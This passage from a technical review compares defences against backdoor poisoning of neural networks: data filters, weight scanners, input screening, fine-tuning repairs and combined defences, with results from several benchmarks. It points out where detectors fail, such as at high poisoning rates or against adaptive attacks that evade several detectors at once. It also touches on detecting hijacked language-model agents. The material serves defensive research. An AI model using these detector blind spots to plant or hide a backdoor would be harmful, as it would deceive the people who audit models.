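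The repair lowered the ASR to below 2% for five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10, and to 10.9% for BadNets. On GTSRB, the average ASR fell from 99.0% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy went from 94.2% to 93.9%. The reconstructed vector may not always be necessary. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that doesn't try to identify the backdoor, did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 2.0% and clean accuracy of 92.9%. But on GTSRB it left an average ASR of 34.1%.

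In principle, training against the vector should also protect against any other pattern that shifts the features the same way. The main experiments tested only the original triggers.

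## Which defence suits what a defender knows and can access?

A defender who holds the training data should usually filter it and retrain the model, because the data contain the poisoned samples. A defender who has only the finished model can look for signs of a backdoor in its weights and features, and fine-tune it as a precaution. A defender who can only query the model can test how its answers change with the input, but can't test claims about its feature space. No method performs best in every independent comparison, and a defence that does well on one dataset may fail on another.

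| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | Access it needs | Observation that would show it failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison forms a separate minority within its label | Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, Activation Clustering | Training data and a network trained on them | Poisoned samples lie among the clean ones, or make up half the label or more |
| The network learns poison before clean data | ABL | Training data and control of training | The samples with the lowest early loss are clean |
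| Poison causes extreme activations in some layer | FLARE | Training data and a network trained on them | Poisoned samples stay within the clean range at every layer |
| Backdoor neurons are idle on clean inputs | Fine-pruning | Weights and clean images | Pruning lowers clean accuracy before it lowers the ASR |
| One small patch works on most images | Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean images | A trigger made for one image fails on others |
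| One small patch gives all images similar features | DECREE | An encoder and unlabelled images | Triggered images stay spread out in feature space |
| The trigger shifts all features in much the same way | Reconstruction of trigger-activated changes | Weights and clean images | The trigger moves different images in very different directions |
| Triggered inputs lie far from clean features at some layer | TED++ | Activations of the running model and a few clean images per class | At every layer, triggered inputs are as close to clean features as clean inputs are |
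| The trigger still works after blending | STRIP | Queries that return probabilities, and clean images | The network is as unsure about blends of triggered inputs as about blends of clean ones |

ABL trains the network briefly, isolates the samples whose loss falls fastest, and later makes the network unlearn them.

Most of the observations in the last column require a known trigger. A defender can plant one in a copy of the training data and then run the defence on the result. A defence that misses the planted trigger is a poor choice for that dataset and network. Even if it finds the planted trigger, it might still miss the attacker's, so it's worth planting several kinds of trigger.

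### Holding the training data

For the filters that look for a minority, the poisoning rate matters less than the share of the target label that is poisoned. If relabelled poison makes up a fraction p of the dataset and the target class's own images a fraction q, this share is

p / (p + q).

On CIFAR-10, q is 10%, so a poisoning rate of 1% leaves 9% of the target label poisoned, and a rate of 10% leaves half of it poisoned. On CIFAR-100, q is only 1%, so a rate of 1% leaves half of the target label poisoned, and a rate of 5% leaves 83% of it poisoned.

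Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger and a small residual network. The AUROC of Spectral Signatures fell from 0.934 at 1% poisoning to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. Tamang doesn't explain the last result, but the scoring rule seems to account for it. When the poisoned and clean groups are the same size, the overall average lies midway between them. Both groups are then equally far from the average, so their squared scores are similar even if the groups are well separated.

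Activation Clustering found 91.6% of the poisoned examples at a 1% poisoning rate, 96.0% at 5% and none at 10%. This version flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of a label's examples. Poisoned examples make up 33% of the label at 5% poisoning, just under that limit, and exceed it at 10%.

SPECTRE is a reasonable choice when poison is rare, given its results with 150 poisoned samples in Qi and colleagues' tests. FLARE is better supported when poison is common, since its tests used 5,000 samples. A defender who has some trusted images can use SCAn or ASSET, and ASSET works without labels.

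Defences based on early loss seem less dependable. *BackdoorBench* ran ABL against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and checked the 500 images that ABL isolated. At 10% poisoning all 500 were poisoned, but at 5% none were. The same study found that networks learned BadNets samples more slowly than clean ones, perhaps because random cropping and flipping disturb a small patch. This is an awkward exception, because researchers test defences against BadNets more often than against any other attack.

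High poisoning rates are also common in tests of defences that need no clean reference data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) compares its own method with four others of this kind, but mostly at a 10% poisoning rate, so the results give little evidence of how well these defences work when poison is rare.

### Receiving a trained model and a few clean samples

A defender without the training data can't check whether poisoned samples formed a cluster, but can still look for an unusually small patch, an unusually short shift in feature space, or neurons that clean images don't use.

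All of these tests need a threshold for "unusual", and the right threshold depends on how clean models vary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that scores the weight changes from fine-tuning. The scanner wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. The scanner's published false-positive rate came from models that shared one training recipe, but a defender usually doesn't know how a downloaded model was trained.

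A defender with enough computing power can train reference models. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses pools of 50 clean and 50 deliberately poisoned models to audit a provider's model. Such pools help most if they include models with backdoors like the attacker's.

Detection also gets harder when the attacker poisons less of the training data. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), an existing detector, MMBD, found 98% of WaNet backdoors and 66% of BPP backdoors on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Detection rates were much lower for all methods in the paper's main tests, which used less poisoned data. The paper notes that the original papers had used the higher poisoning rates.

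A negative test is weak evidence, so the defender may want to repair the model anyway. Repair can lower its accuracy even if it is clean. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied eight defences to networks that had seen at most ten poisoned images and had not learned the trigger. Seven lowered clean accuracy, by between 0.13 percentage points (plain fine-tuning) and 5.70 (I-BAU, which searches for harmful input changes and trains the network to resist them). The eighth, ABL, ruined most of the networks. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 with all of it.

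Fine-tuning is therefore an easy precaution, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor. On *BackdoorBench*'s standard setup, with 10% BadNets poison, it brought the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 networks that Xu and colleagues trained. On their own setup, with 5% poison, it did so in only one of eight networks. The setups also differ in other ways, but *BackdoorBench* had already found that fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse's repair often work worst at intermediate poisoning rates.

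Its explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights only if there are errors to correct. In one of its tests, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at 5% poisoning, compared with 92% at 10%. At 5%, fine-tuning on clean images barely changed the neurons' responses to triggered images.

### How rankings change between comparisons

*BackdoorBench* is the broadest of these comparisons. It tests 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, at five poisoning rates, and reports 11,492 attack-defence pairings. Most defences handled BadNets easily. Blend remained difficult to defend against on all four datasets, although it dates from 2017. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets.

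In *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on defences and found that over 73% tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while about 20% used ImageNet. They then ran about 15 defences against five attacks in more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%.

The ranking of NAD and Metasift reversed between the larger datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. NAD had the best overall balance on CIFAR-100, with an ASR of about 25% and clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s on convolutional networks, but it severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. Metasift, which selects a clean subset of the training data, was the only method that worked well on ImageNet, with an ASR of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was about 12%, even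 with no poison in the data.

The poisoning rate mattered too. After Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-100, the average ASR was 41.4% at 0.5% poisoning and 95.3% at 20%. Part of this increase comes from the attacks, which are weaker at low rates. For BadExpert, a defence that did little to lower the ASR, the averages at those two rates were 66.8% and 98.7%. So Spectral Signatures seems to have helped at 0.5%, when about a third of the images with the target label were poisoned, but it achieved almost nothing at 20%, when about 95% of them were.

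These results probably understate what the defences can do, because Abad and colleagues used the default settings throughout. But a defender who can't simulate an attack has no good way to tune them, so the defaults may be a realistic test. When the team repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, so a small difference between two methods in a single run is weak evidence that one is better.

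Karayalçin and colleagues cite the public *BackdoorBench* results as evidence that defences designed for convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. Tests by Abad and colleagues mostly support this. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace lowered the attack success rate to about 7% on a DenseNet but only to about 51% on a ViT-B/16. Metasift, however, also worked on the transformer on ImageNet.

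Part of the problem is practical, because several pruning methods in *BackdoorBench* use statistics from batch-normalisation layers, as FLARE does, and standard vision transformers have no such layers. It's less clear that transformers are easier to attack. Subramanya (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor*, found the standard ViT the least robust of the architectures tested. But some attacks on the downloaded transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied reached an ASR of only 40% to 70% at 1% poisoning.

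Clean accuracy in the *BackdoorBench* tables can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues found that three of the benchmark's attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware Dynamic) train the network at a learning rate that never falls. These networks have lower accuracy before repair, and fine-tuning partly completes their training. Three repairs raised the accuracy of unpoisoned networks by an average of 1.84 points when the networks were trained with WaNet's schedule, but lowered it by 0.78 points with the standard schedule. The schedule can therefore make a repair appear to improve accuracy under one attack and reduce it under another. Comparisons of defences against the same attack aren't affected, because the defences all start from the same network.

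### Screening inputs and the cost of false alarms

A defender who runs the model can examine each input as it arrives. TED++ reads activations at several layers and *IBD-PSC* (2024) rescales the weights, so both need the model itself. They can test whether a triggered input behaves differently from clean ones, but the result is useful only if false alarms are rare enough.

Suppose that one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, and that a detector catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In 10,000 inputs, it will raise 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms and catch 0.95 triggered inputs on average, so only about one flagged input in 527 is triggered. In a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, 95% of the flagged inputs would be triggered, so the same detector would look excellent. *TED-LaST* sets its threshold at a 5% false-positive rate and calls this acceptable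 in practice. Whether it is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are and on what happens to a flagged input.

A high AUROC isn't enough to show that a detector will suit a defender, because it summarises performance over all thresholds and the defender has to use one. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.99. With the threshold raised to allow only one false alarm per 10,000 clean inputs, it would catch only a third of triggered inputs.

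Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at the threshold a defender uses. Suppose one detector scores 98% of triggered inputs above every clean one and the other 2% at random. Its AUROC is 0.99, and it can catch 98% of attacks with no false alarms. Suppose another scores 1% of clean inputs above every triggered one and the rest below. Its AUROC is also 0.99, but it can't catch any attacks without flagging about 100 of every 10,000 clean inputs.

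*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports false-alert figures for a related problem, detecting language-model agents that an attacker has hijacked. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of cases were attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

Many tests are too small to measure the relevant false-alarm rates. The TED++ tests seem to have used 50 clean inputs each, so a single false alarm would count as 2%. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 clean inputs without a false alarm.

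Those clean inputs should also resemble the traffic the model will receive. *SpecGuard* (2026) screens queries to a language model by checking how often the model accepts words drafted by a smaller one. Most false alarms came from clean queries with unusually low acceptance, and most of these had short replies. A fixed threshold can also become less reliable when the mix of queries changes, so the defender may need to reset it.

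A defender can reduce the burden by screening only the decisions that matter most, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests for detectors of deception. For example, a building's operator might screen only the face-recognition results that would open a door. If attacks are concentrated among those results, a larger share of the alarms will be real.

False alarms usually do less harm when a defender is filtering training data. Wrongly removing 5% of 50,000 images leaves 47,500, often with little effect on accuracy. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found that its detectors also flagged noisy images and captions in clean web data, but these weren't helping training anyway. The harm is greater if the removed images all belong to one rare subgroup, such as seaplanes.

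### Having only query access

A defender with only query access can test accounts of clusters, directions or distances in feature space only indirectly, through their consequences for the output. STRIP does this by blending images, while SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same. Both assume that the trigger still works after the change, but Input-Aware Dynamic and WaNet triggers often fail under blending.

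The available results aren't encouraging. *RPP* (2026), which presents a rival detector, reports that SCALE-UP caught every BadNets sample but wrongly flagged 19.3% of clean ones. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, the attack success rate after SCALE-UP was still 48.6% to 84.3%, depending on the poisoning rate. STRIP is also expensive for a defender who pays by the query, because testing 10,000 inputs with 100 blends each takes a million extra queries.

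A defender in this position may do better to compare the model's answers with those of one from an unrelated supplier. This test doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, but ordinary mistakes by either model will also cause disagreements.

### Does it help to combine defences?

Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences. This can work if the layers fail on different backdoors, but many of the methods above rely on the same separation between poisoned and clean features.

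Tamang's study tested one such combination, which averaged a spectral rank and a clustering flag for each sample. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, the AUROC rose from 0.934 for Spectral Signatures alone to 0.968 for the combination. With 5% poisoning, it rose from 0.811 to 0.963. At 10%, both methods failed and so did the combination, with an AUROC of 0.545. The study doesn't show that the combined score beats Activation Clustering alone, because it reports that method with a different measure.

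Requiring both methods to agree can make detection worse. In one run on chest X-rays, Activation Clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, but the two methods agreed on only 145 of them. Agreement is more useful when false alarms are the main problem. Two detectors that each catch 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones would each produce 500 false alarms on 10,000 clean inputs. If their errors are independent, requiring both to flag an input reduces the false alarms to 25 and still catches about 90% of triggered inputs. If both wrongly flag the same clean inputs, all 500 false alarms remain.

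Flagging whatever either method flags has the opposite effect. The results in *RPP* show when this is worthwhile. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, Spectral Signatures caught 12.1% of the poison and Activation Clustering 9.3%, so together they can't have caught more than 21.4%. ASSET caught 92.1%. Against the adaptive patch attack, Activation Clustering caught 91.7% and ASSET only 55.7%. Using both would therefore have caught at least 91.7% of the poison in either attack. But it would also have removed at least 26.7% of the clean samples in the first case and 21.3% in the second. (Qi and colleagues had found that Activation Clustering caught none of the adaptive patch poison, so this result evidently depends on the setup.)

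An attacker who knows about a combination of defences may be able to defeat them all at once. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined three separately designed detectors of adversarial examples and found the combination not much more secure than each one alone, because inputs that fooled one detector often fooled the others. Xia and colleagues' attack likewise weakened three backdoor detectors at once.

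Some defences also interfere with each other, as *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) found when it tested 48 combinations of defences against various threats. For example, an owner may plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark to prove that a model is theirs, but training methods that limit the influence of unusual examples, such as differential privacy, can suppress it.

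The most promising pairs of defences rely on assumptions that fail under different conditions. Clustering and distance tests work less well when triggered features merge with those of the target class. Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense disabled backdoors that Xia and colleagues' attack hid this way. A defender who screens inputs by distance could therefore add this repair to disable the backdoors that screening is most likely to miss.
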